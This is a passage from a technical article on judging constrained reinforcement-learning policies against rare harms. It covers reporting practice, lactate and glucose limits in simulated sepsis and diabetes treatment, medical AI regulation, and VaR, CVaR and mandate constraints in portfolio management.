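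The ratio also fails when the safer policy earns more. The human demonstrators on the box task had no cost and earned 7.46, about five times as much as SAC, so their ratio would be about −0.25, lower than any tested algorithm's. Their result also shows that SAC earned far less than the best achievable return, so the measured fall in reward is not the reward lost to the constraint.

The ratio also does not show whether a policy is safe enough. In the three-action example, switching from aggressive to cautious lowers the cost by 90 per cent and the reward by 20 per cent, for a ratio of 4.5. Acting cautiously one time in a hundred gives the same ratio, although it prevents less than 1 per cent of the events. Always deferring has a ratio of 1.4, but this is an average over the whole change. The last step, from cautious to deferring, gives up 50,000 units of reward per event prevented.

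The SafeQIL results come from three training runs per method, and on the button task SafeQIL's cost was 70 with a standard deviation of 73. Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a stricter ratio that adds one standard deviation to the cost and subtracts one from the reward. On that task, a competing method, SAC-GAIL, scores 0.68 to SafeQIL's 0.64 on the simple ratio, but 0.34 to SafeQIL's 0.39 on the stricter one. A designer who wants a single figure should use the reward given up per event prevented, which doesn't depend on the zero point, and report it with the remaining event probability.

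### What to report

A comparison of policies under a constraint on a rare event should include:

1. **The return with and without the harm counted**, along with the value of *H*. The difference between the two shows how much of the result depends on that value.
2. **The average cost and the tail cost**, with the tail level and the number of test episodes that fall in the tail. If that number is one, the figure is a maximum and the report should call it that.
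3. **The number of events and the number of episodes.** For a policy without events, the report should give the upper bound from the rule of three. If the tester used importance sampling, it should also give the effective number of trials.
4. **Intervals for each of these figures.** Variation between test episodes and variation between training runs need separate intervals, because more test episodes do not make up for having trained only a few policies.
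5. **Results at several budgets**, including an agent trained without the constraint. A single budget gives one point on the curve and no shadow price. Hou and colleagues used one budget per task and no unconstrained agent, so their benchmark cannot separate the reward loss from the shortfall.

The table applies the first four items to the three-action example, with a test of 20,000 episodes per action. It uses *H* = 5,000 and assumes that the number of events observed for each action equals the expected number. The 95 per cent intervals reflect only uncertainty about the event probability.

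| | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Events in 20,000 episodes | 20 | 2 |
| Event probability | 0.001 (0.0006 to 0.0015) | 0.0001 (0.00001 to 0.0004) |
| Return without the harm | 10 | 8 |
| Return with the harm | 5 (2.3 to 6.9) | 7.5 (6.2 to 7.9) |
| Average cost | 5 (3.1 to 7.7) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.8) |
| Tail cost (worst 1,000 episodes) | 100 (61 to 154) | 10 (1 to 36) |

When the harm is counted, the cautious action earns 2.5 more, with an interval from about 0.2 to 4.8, so a test of this size is barely large enough to show that it is better. The test does not show that the cautious action meets a budget of 0.0002, because two events in 20,000 episodes give an upper bound of about 0.0003.

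## Setting and judging constraints in medical treatment

The clinic in the three-action example measures health benefit as a single number and knows which deaths the drug caused. Real treatment policies must rely on what a ward can measure, such as organ function or blood glucose. The choice of measures determines which harms the reward already counts and which need a constraint.

### A lactate limit in sepsis treatment

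In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained policies to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A policy sets the patient's oxygen, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It also chooses how long to wait before the next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours, and may make only a limited number of decisions in four days.

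The agent's reward is the negative of the patient's score on a version of SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure, minus a penalty for vasopressors. This version gives up to 4 points each for the lungs, liver, nervous system and circulation and up to 2 for the kidneys, and a higher score is worse. It leaves out blood clotting because too many values were missing. The reward does not include survival.

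The constraint limits lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The researchers set the limit at 8.5 mmol/L. They acknowledge that this is lenient, since doctors regard levels above 2 as abnormal and levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. In a hospital, the people responsible for the patients should set the limit. To work out the reward given up per death prevented, they would need to know how many deaths a given limit prevents, which the study does not estimate.

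Lactate can rise between two decisions, so the constraint covers every moment of the treatment period *T*:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(x_t)\le 0\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,T]\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $x_t$ is the patient's state, and *g* is positive when the state is unsafe. Wang and colleagues prove that checking the patient only at decision times is enough if the check includes a margin:

$$g(x_k)+L\,m_k\le 0$$

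The number $m_k$ bounds how far the patient's state can drift before the next decision, and *L* limits how much *g* can change per unit of drift. In each interval, the drift can exceed its bound or the policy can fail the check. If each has probability at most ε, the chance of any failure over *K* intervals is at most 2*K*ε, so setting ε to α/(2*K*) satisfies the constraint. With α at 5 per cent and eight decisions, ε is about 0.3 per cent. The margin can grow exponentially with the waiting time, so a policy can wait longer only if the patient starts further from the limit.

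A margin that depended on the waiting time made training unstable, so the researchers used a constant margin in the experiments. For example, they trained agents with a lactate threshold of 3.5 or 2.8 instead of 8.5. The proof therefore doesn't cover the policies they tested.

The experiment used a simulator built from one patient's hospital record. It compared two constrained algorithms, CPO and PCPO, with two unconstrained ones, SAC and TRPO. Each algorithm trained one policy with freely chosen waiting times and one with equal intervals. The table gives the results with eight decisions, over 500 simulated runs per policy. A run counts as safe if lactate stays below 8.5 from hour 20 onwards.

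| Method | Constraint | Timing | Mean SOFA score | Mean lactate | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | Chosen | 7.85 | 6.23 | 100% |
| PCPO | Yes | Chosen | 7.92 | 5.83 | 99.6% |
| SAC | No | Chosen | 8.92 | 6.60 | 25.8% |
| TRPO | No | Chosen | 8.59 | 9.75 | 3.2% |
| CPO | Yes | Equal | 8.15 | 8.53 | 0.6% |
| PCPO | Yes | Equal | 8.06 | 7.85 | 4.6% |
| SAC | No | Equal | 8.25 | 8.24 | 0% |
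| TRPO | No | Equal | 8.08 | 8.54 | 0.2% |

With freely chosen timing, the constrained agents were safer and better at limiting organ failure. But they broke the limit in at least 95 per cent of runs with 12-hour intervals, so training with a constrained algorithm alone did not produce a safe policy.

Meeting the lactate limit is also weak evidence that a policy avoids other harms. The researchers measured how often each policy stepped up treatment when the patient's oxygen saturation or urine output was too low. CPO with chosen timing did so 88 per cent of the time and PCPO only 16 per cent, although nearly all of PCPO's runs counted as safe.

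### Why the constrained agents did better

Wang and colleagues explain that the lactate limit stops the policy from exploiting treatments that raise short-term reward but destabilise the patient. But the constraint can't have raised the best achievable reward, since SAC and TRPO could have chosen the same treatments as CPO.

Discounting doesn't explain the result either. The discount factor was 0.997, so even if it were applied every hour, reward at the end of the four days would keep 75 per cent of its value. An agent that maximised this objective would have little reason to sacrifice the patient's later condition.

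Poor training is a more likely explanation. An agent that chooses its own timing can choose equal intervals, so its best policy must be at least as good as the best one with equal intervals. Yet SAC and TRPO had worse organ scores when they could choose their timing. The limit may have helped CPO and PCPO find good policies that the other two missed. The agents also trained with very little random noise and were tested with twenty times as much, which could favour policies that keep a margin.

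The simulator itself gives the agent few reasons to let lactate rise. It combines simple equations with a neural network that corrects them. The equation for the patient's level of consciousness (GCS), for example, is

$$\frac{d\,\text{GCS}}{dt}=-k_5[\text{Lac}]^+-k_6[-\text{SpO}_2]^+$$

where Lac is lactate, SpO₂ is oxygen saturation, both are measured relative to their normal levels, and [·]⁺ replaces negative values with zero. In the other equations, high lactate lowers blood oxygen and urine output and raises bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. It therefore worsens four of the five parts of the organ score. The fifth part is the vasopressor dose, which raises lactate.

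Keeping lactate low already tends to increase this reward. If the policy that maximises the reward keeps lactate below 8.5, the constraint isn't binding and the reward loss is zero.

Real sepsis treatment involves trade-offs that these equations omit. The simulator does not track blood pressure, so its equations give vasopressors no benefit, only higher lactate and less urine. In the equations, fluids improve oxygen, urine output and lactate, and giving too much does no harm. The neural network may add some of the missing effects, but the study is weak evidence that a lactate limit would have no downside in real patients.

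Further tests in the study also fail to show how much the limit reduces reward. In tests with ten decisions, the researchers varied the cost limit used in training, and the organ score rose and fell without a clear pattern. Loosening a limit can't lower the best achievable reward, so much of this variation must come from training and testing. In simulators fitted to groups of similar patients, every method they tried, including TRPO without a constraint, stayed below the threshold of 8.5, so the researchers had to lower it to 3.5 to see any difference in safety.

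The differences in organ score are also small and, according to Wang and colleagues, of unproven clinical importance. Even if the simulator were exact, 500 runs without a failure would give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 0.6 per cent on CPO's failure probability, by the rule of three.

### A benchmark with more patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger benchmark built by many of the same researchers. The benchmark contains 770 simulated sepsis patients, each fitted to one person's record, and 70 of them are test patients. A second comparison uses 15 test patients and groups patients differently.

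The cost at each decision is the number of warning signs present: lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, oxygen saturation of 88 per cent or less, or a high vasopressor dose. The budget is an average of 0.1 per decision, which allows each patient an average total of two warning signs over 20 decisions in four days. If the decisions are evenly spaced and lactate is the only problem, that is roughly ten hours with lactate at or above 4 mmol/L.

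The table compares PPO and TRPO with and without a Lagrange multiplier, using policies trained separately for each patient. Each cell gives the result without the constraint, then with it.

| Algorithm and timing | 70 patients: SOFA score | 70 patients: time with safe lactate | 15 patients: SOFA score | 15 patients: time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, equal | 5.75 → 5.74 | 91% → 98% | 6.56 → 6.82 | 79% → 93% |
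| PPO, chosen | 5.45 → 5.55 | 91% → 97% | 5.92 → 6.23 | 65% → 78% |
| TRPO, equal | 6.46 → 6.41 | 93% → 97% | 7.36 → 7.59 | 74% → 92% |
| TRPO, chosen | 6.27 → 6.20 | 90% → 96% | 7.00 → 7.09 | 74% → 83% |

Among the 70 patients, the constraint kept lactate at safe levels for longer without consistently changing organ scores. Among the 15 patients, all four constrained versions had slightly worse organ scores, by 0.01 to 0.02 points for each extra hour of safe lactate.

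This loss in reward may be real, since the unconstrained agents spent more time above the lactate limit in the smaller group and so had more to change. But the differences are at most 0.31 points, much smaller than the spread between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

The averages may also hide a loss in the larger group. According to *MedGym*, most of its patients never exceeded the lactate limit, and a few who started with high levels accounted for most of the excess. A lactate limit causes no loss for a patient who would stay below 4 anyway. Someone judging the constraint should therefore also report the loss among the patients whose treatment it changes.

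The benchmark's second task is to keep blood pressure within a target range in patients with acute hypotension. The researchers did not run any algorithm both with and without the constraint on this task, so the results can't show whether the constraint reduced reward, but they show that a budget can be hard to interpret. The cost is the sum of penalties for four problems, and the budget allows an average cost of 0.8. The penalty for lactate between 2 and 6 mmol/L is half the excess over 2. A patient with no other problem can stay at 3.6 indefinitely without exceeding the budget, although the benchmark counts only levels below 2 as safe. Lactate averaged about 3.6 under the policies trained on pooled patients.

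### Safety on patients the agent has not seen

Each policy in the table trained on a simulator of the patient it would treat, an advantage no doctor has. When the agents trained on pooled patients instead, the constraint did not consistently improve safety. Across the 15 patients, PPO with chosen timing kept lactate safe 86 per cent of the time without the constraint and 77 per cent with it.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this problem in simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but the patient may not follow the advice. They trained eight constrained algorithms for three forms of the disease and three age groups. They trained each policy on one patient, then tested it on nine others for a week.

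The researchers measured the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that weights low glucose more heavily than high glucose. Their example safety requirements were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average for the training patients, but none did for new patients, where those seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. The eighth, PCPO, had not learned the task and stayed below 40 per cent of time in range for both groups.

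Training on one patient is a severe test, and the drop might be smaller with records from many patients. The result still shows that meeting a constraint in training gives assurance only for patients who respond to treatment much as the training patients did.

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter. It predicts each patient's glucose over the next two hours, adapting to their recent readings, and makes the policy less likely to choose doses that would take glucose too low or too high. The table gives the time in range without the filter and the percentage points the filter added on new patients.

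| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Filter: type 1 | Filter: type 2, pump | Filter: type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

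The filter could improve both treatment and safety because it gave the policy new information, as the blood test did in the clinic example. Time in range also measures both benefit and safety, so these goals conflict less than in the three-action example. The study did not include an unconstrained agent, so it cannot show how much the constraints themselves reduced reward.

The filter didn't help on every measure. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, it made glucose more variable under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

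The predictive filter's guarantee also has a gap. The filter aims to keep glucose above 70 and uses a threshold of 80 to allow for a prediction error of 10. If the prediction is too high by more than 10 with probability at most α, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. But small errors caused repeated overcorrection when glucose was between 60 and 80, so the researchers switch the check off in that range and rely on the original policy.

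### Dangerous readings that averaging hides

Hospitals can rarely let an agent learn by trying treatments on patients, so most researchers train it on past records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 such studies. Only three tested their policies prospectively on people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on past data. Of the 50, 43 divided their data into fixed time intervals, often averaging the values within each interval.

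Averaging can remove evidence of harm from the data before anyone applies a constraint. If a patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL for half an hour and 120 for the next three and a half hours, the four-hour average is 111, which would satisfy a limit on dangerously low glucose.

Grouping patient records into time intervals can also reverse cause and effect. Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients receiving insulin. When staff raised the dose in response to high glucose, they typically did so within 14 minutes, so both events often fell in the same interval. A common method pairs each dose with the average glucose from the previous interval, which makes the high reading look like a result of the new dose. This happened to more than 70 per cent of the pairs they examined, even with one-hour intervals.

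To measure the effect on treatment, they ran a trial with 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulator is one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. A moderately skilled agent acted as the doctor and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on its records, with 50 runs for each version of the data:

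- With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded treatment clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. The third only imitated it.
- With each decision split into ten-minute steps, only one algorithm improved on the doctor, and only modestly.
- With two-hour averages, none did.
- With four-hour averages, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60 per cent worse than agents trained on the original timing.

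The usual check on past data did not reveal the problem. For agents trained on averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the doctor's, but the agents actually matched the doctor or did worse. The check used the same averaged data, so it repeated the same errors. On data with the original timing, its predictions were fairly accurate. The size of the effect in a hospital could differ, because the simulated decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

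This trial used a penalty instead of a constraint. The agent lost 10,000 in reward if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL, which also ended the episode. Ideal glucose earns 51 per ten-minute step, so the penalty equals about 33 hours of ideal control. The agent also loses any reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, but episodes last only 48 hours. Few patients would accept a life-threatening event in exchange for a few days of perfect glucose. A designer who uses a penalty can do this calculation before training and ask doctors whether the result makes sense.

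### Judging rare harms from past records

Even with accurate timing, a record contains only the treatment the patient received. Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 patients with eight treatment decisions each, and a proposed policy matches the doctors' choices 70 per cent of the time at each decision. If the matches are independent, only about 1,150 patients received the proposed treatment throughout. Even if none of them had a fatal reaction, the upper bound on the risk would be 0.26 per cent, which is 26 times a budget of 0.01 per cent.

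Those 1,150 patients may not be typical either. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, deaths from the illness can look like deaths from the drug. If they avoid giving it to patients with a known allergy, the drug looks safer in the records than it would be under a policy that ignores allergies.

Fitting a simulator to the records doesn't remove the problem. *MedGym* points out that a simulator that matches what happened to a patient may still be wrong about treatments the patient never had, and that more records of the same kind can't settle whether it is. The paper suggests evidence from trials, independent checks of the physiology, or data covering more treatments together with explicit assumptions about cause and effect.

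A hospital could use past records to reject bad policies, then test the remaining ones on simulated patients not used in training. Next, it could run a policy alongside its doctors, without acting on the advice, to see how often the policy proposes something they consider dangerous. Only a trial in which patients receive the recommended treatments can measure the outcomes. Even if none of 1,000 patients in a trial had a fatal reaction, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of such reactions would be about 0.3 per cent. For rarer harms, the hospital has to rely on restricting which treatments the policy may choose and on continued monitoring.

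### What current rules require

The FDA's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans allows manufacturers of medical devices that use AI to obtain approval in advance for specified software changes. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will test the result and what result is good enough. In effect, this defines a set of permitted updates. The guidance recommends a process but sets no general limit on the probability of harm, leaving the numbers to each application.

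Article 9 of the EU's AI Act also requires a process, in which the provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold, so the provider has to choose one. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

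Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began on October 5, 2026, limits which actions the company's AI can take. The AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the oversight loosens. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

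These numbers are counts of patients, not limits on risk. If none of the first 100 patients suffered a serious harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent, and if none of the first 500 did, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. The reviews can catch common mistakes, but most of the protection against a rare severe reaction comes from the short list of treatments.

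## Setting and judging constraints in trading and portfolio management

A trading desk measures both its profits and its losses in money, and others will pay it to take on the risk of a rare loss. Buyers of protection against a market crash generally pay more than the loss they expect, because they want to be rid of the risk. A desk that refuses such risks therefore tends to earn a lower average return, even if its accounts include every loss in full.

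### Selling insurance against crashes

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, illustrated the problem with an invented hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sells *put options* on the stock market, which pay the buyer if the market falls below an agreed level, like insurance against a crash. It sets aside capital to guarantee that it can pay, and uses the proceeds of each sale to make larger bets. A large enough fall in the market eventually wipes out the capital, and the investors lose everything, as the economist James Hamilton explains on his blog Econbrowser.

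No such fall happened between 1992 and 1999. *Econbrowser on Hedge Fund Risk* (2009) repeats Hamilton's figures for those years, which show that $100 million would have grown to $2.7 billion in the fund and to $367 million in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund would have made a profit every year. Hamilton puts the annual returns at 41 per cent for the fund and 16 per cent for the index, although the dollar amounts imply about 51 and 18 per cent over eight years.

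A simplified example with invented numbers shows how little such a record proves. A seller with 100 in capital collects a premium of 1 each month and loses all 100 in a crash. The chance of a crash is 0.5 per cent a month, so the average profit is 0.5 a month. The chance of eight years without a crash is 62 per cent, and the record would then show a profit of 12 a year and no losing month. If competition pushed the premium down to 0.4, the seller would lose 0.1 a month on average, but the chance of a record without losses would still be 62 per cent.

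VaR at 99 per cent doesn't reveal the risk either, because a crash happens in only 0.5 per cent of months. Lo lists VaR among the traditional tools that miss many of the risks in hedge funds. The manager's pay can make matters worse, because a manager who keeps a fifth of each year's profit earns 2.4 a year and doesn't have to pay it back after a crash.

Measuring reward and harm in the same unit also doesn't settle how much risk to take. Suppose the seller reinvests everything, so wealth grows by 1 per cent in each month without a crash and falls to zero in a crash. After 50 years, average wealth is about 19 times the starting amount, but there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing is left. The average comes entirely from the 5 per cent of cases without a crash, in which wealth has grown almost 400-fold. Someone who maximised expected wealth would keep reinvesting, which few people would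 do with their own savings.

### How a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger

A VaR limit can miss a rare loss, and it can also give an investor a reason to make that loss larger. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor does under such a limit. The investor is averse to risk and maximises expected utility, a measure of satisfaction that rises more slowly as wealth grows. The limit requires final wealth *W* to reach a floor *F* with probability at least 1 − α:

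$$\max_W\;\mathbb{E}[u(W)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi W]\le W_0,\qquad \mathbb{P}(W\ge F)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The first constraint is the investor's budget, which equals initial wealth $W_0$. The *state price* ξ is today's price of one dollar delivered in a particular outcome, divided by the probability of that outcome. It is highest in a crash, when money is scarce.

The argument then has four steps:

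1. Without a limit, the investor ends up with the least wealth in the worst markets, because a dollar there costs the most to secure in advance.
2. To meet the limit, the investor has to raise wealth to the floor in enough outcomes. The cost of doing so in any one outcome depends on its state price and on how far wealth would otherwise fall below the floor. Both are largest in the worst markets.
3. The limit counts outcomes by probability alone, so insuring a mild downturn helps as much as insuring an equally likely crash. The cheapest solution is to insure the mild downturns and leave the worst outcomes, with total probability α, uninsured.
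4. The insurance costs money, so the investor has less in all the uninsured outcomes, including the worst ones.

With logarithmic utility and initial wealth of 1, the solution is

$$W=\begin{cases}1/(y\xi) & \text{in good markets}\\ F & \text{in moderately bad markets}\\ 1/(y\xi) & \text{in the worst markets, with total probability }\alpha\end{cases}$$

The budget multiplier *y* is 1 without the limit and higher with it. In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, with a floor of 0.9, an α of 1 per cent and a one-year horizon, *y* is about 1.12, so the investor has 11 per cent less wealth in both the good markets and the worst ones than without the limit.

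As an alternative, they propose limiting the expected loss below the floor, valued at today's prices:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W)^+\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $(F-W)^+$ is the shortfall below the floor, or zero if there is none. Every extra dollar of shortfall now uses up some of the budget ε, so the investor can no longer ignore the size of losses in the worst markets. The investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in those markets, but keeps more than an investor without any limit would.

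The table compares the options using their formulas and example values, with ε set to 1 per cent of initial wealth. Full insurance means wealth never falls below the floor.

| Limit | Average final wealth | Chance of ending below 0.9 | Average wealth in the worst 1% of markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 28% | 0.40 |
| VaR | 1.17 | 1% | 0.35 |
| Expected loss | 1.17 | 3% | 0.65 |
| Full insurance | 1.16 | 0% | 0.90 |

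The VaR limit and the expected-loss limit reduce average wealth by almost the same amount. The VaR limit makes losses of more than 10 per cent much rarer but leaves the investor poorer in a crash than having no limit would. The expected-loss limit allows such losses somewhat more often, but the investor keeps almost twice as much in the worst markets.

Basak and Shapiro report that losses in the worst markets are often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the expected-loss limit. But in the cases they calculated, the VaR limit made those losses only 1 to 10 per cent larger than they would be with no limit. The VaR limit therefore does fairly little additional harm in this model, and its main fault is that it gives no protection against a crash.

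The limit also changes how the investor trades. If the market has fallen and the investor is near the point of abandoning the floor, the best policy is to hold more stocks than without a limit. A recovery would bring wealth back to the floor, and the limit does not restrict how far wealth can fall below it. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than without a limit.

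These results depend on an idealised market in which the investor knows the probabilities, trades continuously at no cost and can buy a payoff tailored to any outcome. The limit applies only on the final date, whereas a bank may check its VaR every day. Basak and Shapiro say the solution keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly.

If many investors follow the same strategy, they can also move prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, VaR limits make stock prices more volatile in downturns and less volatile in good times. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, changed some of the assumptions and found that VaR limits usually reduce volatility and make severe losses less likely. But in their model the limits can make extreme losses more likely when α is fairly high or when investors spend a large share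 of their wealth. Both papers are theoretical, so they show that VaR limits can backfire but don't measure how often they do.

### What a CVaR limit costs an investor

In *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026) calculated the best policy under a limit on CVaR. Their investor starts with wealth of 1 and divides it between cash, which earns nothing, and a stock with an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent. The investor maximises expected gains minus a penalty for variance. The limit requires average final wealth in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes to be at least 0.94. Without the limit, the best policy is to keep 0.40 in the stock at all times.

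They solved the problem in four settings. In the second, the investor also has random income that can't be hedged. In the third, the objective penalises fast trading, so the investor builds up the position gradually. In the fourth, which isn't in the table, the investor's own trades move the stock price. Each table cell gives the result when the limit doesn't bind, then when it does.

| Setting | Average final wealth | Average wealth in the worst 5% | Average amount in the stock |
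|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0322 → 1.0242 | 0.867 → 0.941 | 0.40 → 0.30 |
| Random income | 1.0322 → 1.0206 | 0.862 → 0.941 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| Gradual trading | 1.0247 → 1.0192 | 0.897 → 0.941 | 0.31 → 0.24 |

In the basic setting, the investor gives up 0.8 per cent of initial wealth on average. Like insurance, the limit costs about 1.2 per cent of wealth in the better 95 per cent of outcomes and pays about 7.4 per cent in the worst 5 per cent. With random income, the limit costs more because the investor can offset the extra risk only by holding less stock.

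The fall in average wealth overstates the reward loss, because the investor also values the lower variance. The loss must therefore be measured on the investor's own objective, where the multiplier on the CVaR limit is 0.072. Each further tightening of the limit reduces the objective by at least as much as the one before, so the total loss is at most 0.072 times the improvement in CVaR, or about 0.005.

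Meeting the limit would cost more if the investor held a smaller, constant amount of stock. With this stock, the constant holding would have to be about 0.18, and average final wealth would be about 1.014. The best policy earns 1.024 because it adjusts the holding in response to results. In one simulated year with good returns, the holding rose back to 0.40, while in a bad year it fell to about 0.07. More than half of the cost of a constant holding therefore comes from not making these adjustments.

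This saving depends on being able to sell as losses build up. In the model, the stock price never jumps. If the price crashed overnight, an investor who still held 0.40 could not reduce the position first. The figures are therefore better evidence about a slow decline than about a sudden rare loss.

An investor may also be tempted to change the policy partway. Lelong, Maume-Deschamps and Thevenot (2026), in *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization*, point out that a policy that is best when the investor sets the tail limit may no longer look best later. A fund that recalculates its limit from its current wealth after losing money would get a new loss allowance and could take more risk than the original plan permitted. Whoever sets the limit should therefore state whether it covers the whole period or restarts at each review.

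### The price of an investment mandate

Many funds have an investment mandate, an agreement with the client about what the fund may hold. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow one. The agents divided money each day among ten funds that track stocks, bonds or commodities. The training data covered 2005 to 2020, and the test data covered January 2021 to May 2026.

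The mandate had six rules, which depended on whether a statistical model classified the market as rising, falling or in crisis. Stocks had to make up 40 to 80 per cent of the portfolio in a rising market, 15 to 50 per cent in a falling one and at most 30 per cent in a crisis. The mandate set similar rules for bonds and commodities and limited concentration. No fixed portfolio could satisfy the rules in all three conditions, so the agent had to change its portfolio as conditions changed.

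The researchers compared agents trained without the rules, agents that lost reward for each violation, and agents trained with their own method, which estimates the probability that the agent's choice satisfies the rules and adds a term to the training objective to increase it. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the returns. It also includes strategies that involve no learning. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return divided by its volatility.

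| Strategy | Days in violation | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, market condition not shown | 96% | 116% ± 54 | 0.76 | 3.1% |
| No rules, market condition shown | 98% | 92% ± 56 | 0.69 | 2.7% |
| Penalty for violations | 33% | 59% ± 9 | 0.74 | 1.8% |
| New method, lower weight on the rules | 6% | 42% ± 5 | 0.63 | 1.7% |
| New method, higher weight on the rules | 5% | 40% ± 6 | 0.60 | 1.7% |
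| Simple rule-based allocation | 0% | 58% | 0.80 | 1.7% |
| Equal weights | 7% | 70% | 0.88 | 1.7% |
| S&P 500 fund | 100% | 101% | 0.85 | 2.4% |

Agents trained with the new method earned about 41 per cent, while the agents without rules earned 92 to 116 per cent. Yıldız and colleagues attribute the lower returns to a cautious mandate in a period when stocks did well. The mandate can't explain the whole gap, because the rule-based allocation followed every rule and earned 58 per cent. About 17 points of the gap therefore come from poor learning. The rules explain at most the other 34 to 58 points, since a better strategy within the rules might have earned more than 58 per cent.

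The training results suggest two reasons for the shortfall. In a falling market, the constrained agents kept only 38 per cent in stocks, although the rules allowed 50. They also didn't learn which funds to prefer within each group, because they explored so much at random during training. Better use of past data might not have helped. For each market condition, the researchers chose the permitted portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio in the training data. This approach earned only 31 per cent in the test period.

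Comparison with the equal-weight strategy gives a cleaner estimate of what the rules cost. That strategy puts 10 per cent in each fund, which satisfies the rules in rising and falling markets and breaks them only in a crisis. The rule-based allocation starts from the same portfolio and changes it only when the rules require it, so the two strategies differed only on the 97 crisis days of the test period. Following the rules on those days lowered the total return from 70 to 58 per cent and barely changed the average loss on the worst days. The largest fall from a peak was slightly deeper with the rules, at 21 per cent compared with 20.

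For this strategy and period, the crisis rules reduced return without a visible benefit. They may be meant for a longer or deeper crash than any in the test period, so this result doesn't prove them useless. Without such a crash, we can measure the cost of the protection but not its value, as with the buyers of Lo's put options.

Total return also exaggerates what the agents trained with the new method gave up, because they took less risk. Their annual volatility was 12 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the unconstrained agents. An investor could have matched that lower volatility by putting part of the money in an unconstrained agent's portfolio and the rest in cash. Judging by the Sharpe ratios, that mixture would have earned only one or two percentage points a year more than the agents trained with the new method.

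The constrained agents' results also varied much less between training runs. For the unconstrained agents, the standard deviation of total return was more than 50 percentage points, so the averages of 92 and 116 per cent are uncertain by about 25 points. A fund that trains and uses a single agent also risks getting one from a poor training run. The researchers left out trading costs, which would have reduced the unconstrained agents' returns more because they traded far more often.

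A violation rate of 5 per cent would still be too high for a fund whose client treats every violation as a breach of contract. Violations were also more common in crises. With the higher weight on the rules, the agents broke them on about 25 per cent of crisis days, mostly by holding too much in stocks. This was partly because the statistical model took time to detect a crisis. Yıldız and colleagues say a fund would still need a filter to check each trade.

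A low violation rate can also be misleading. When the researchers loosened the rules until one portfolio could satisfy them in all market conditions, violations fell to zero, but the agent kept nearly the same portfolio even in a crisis. A client who wants the fund to reduce risk in a crisis should therefore check whether the rules require the portfolio to change.

### Training a hedge for a rare jump

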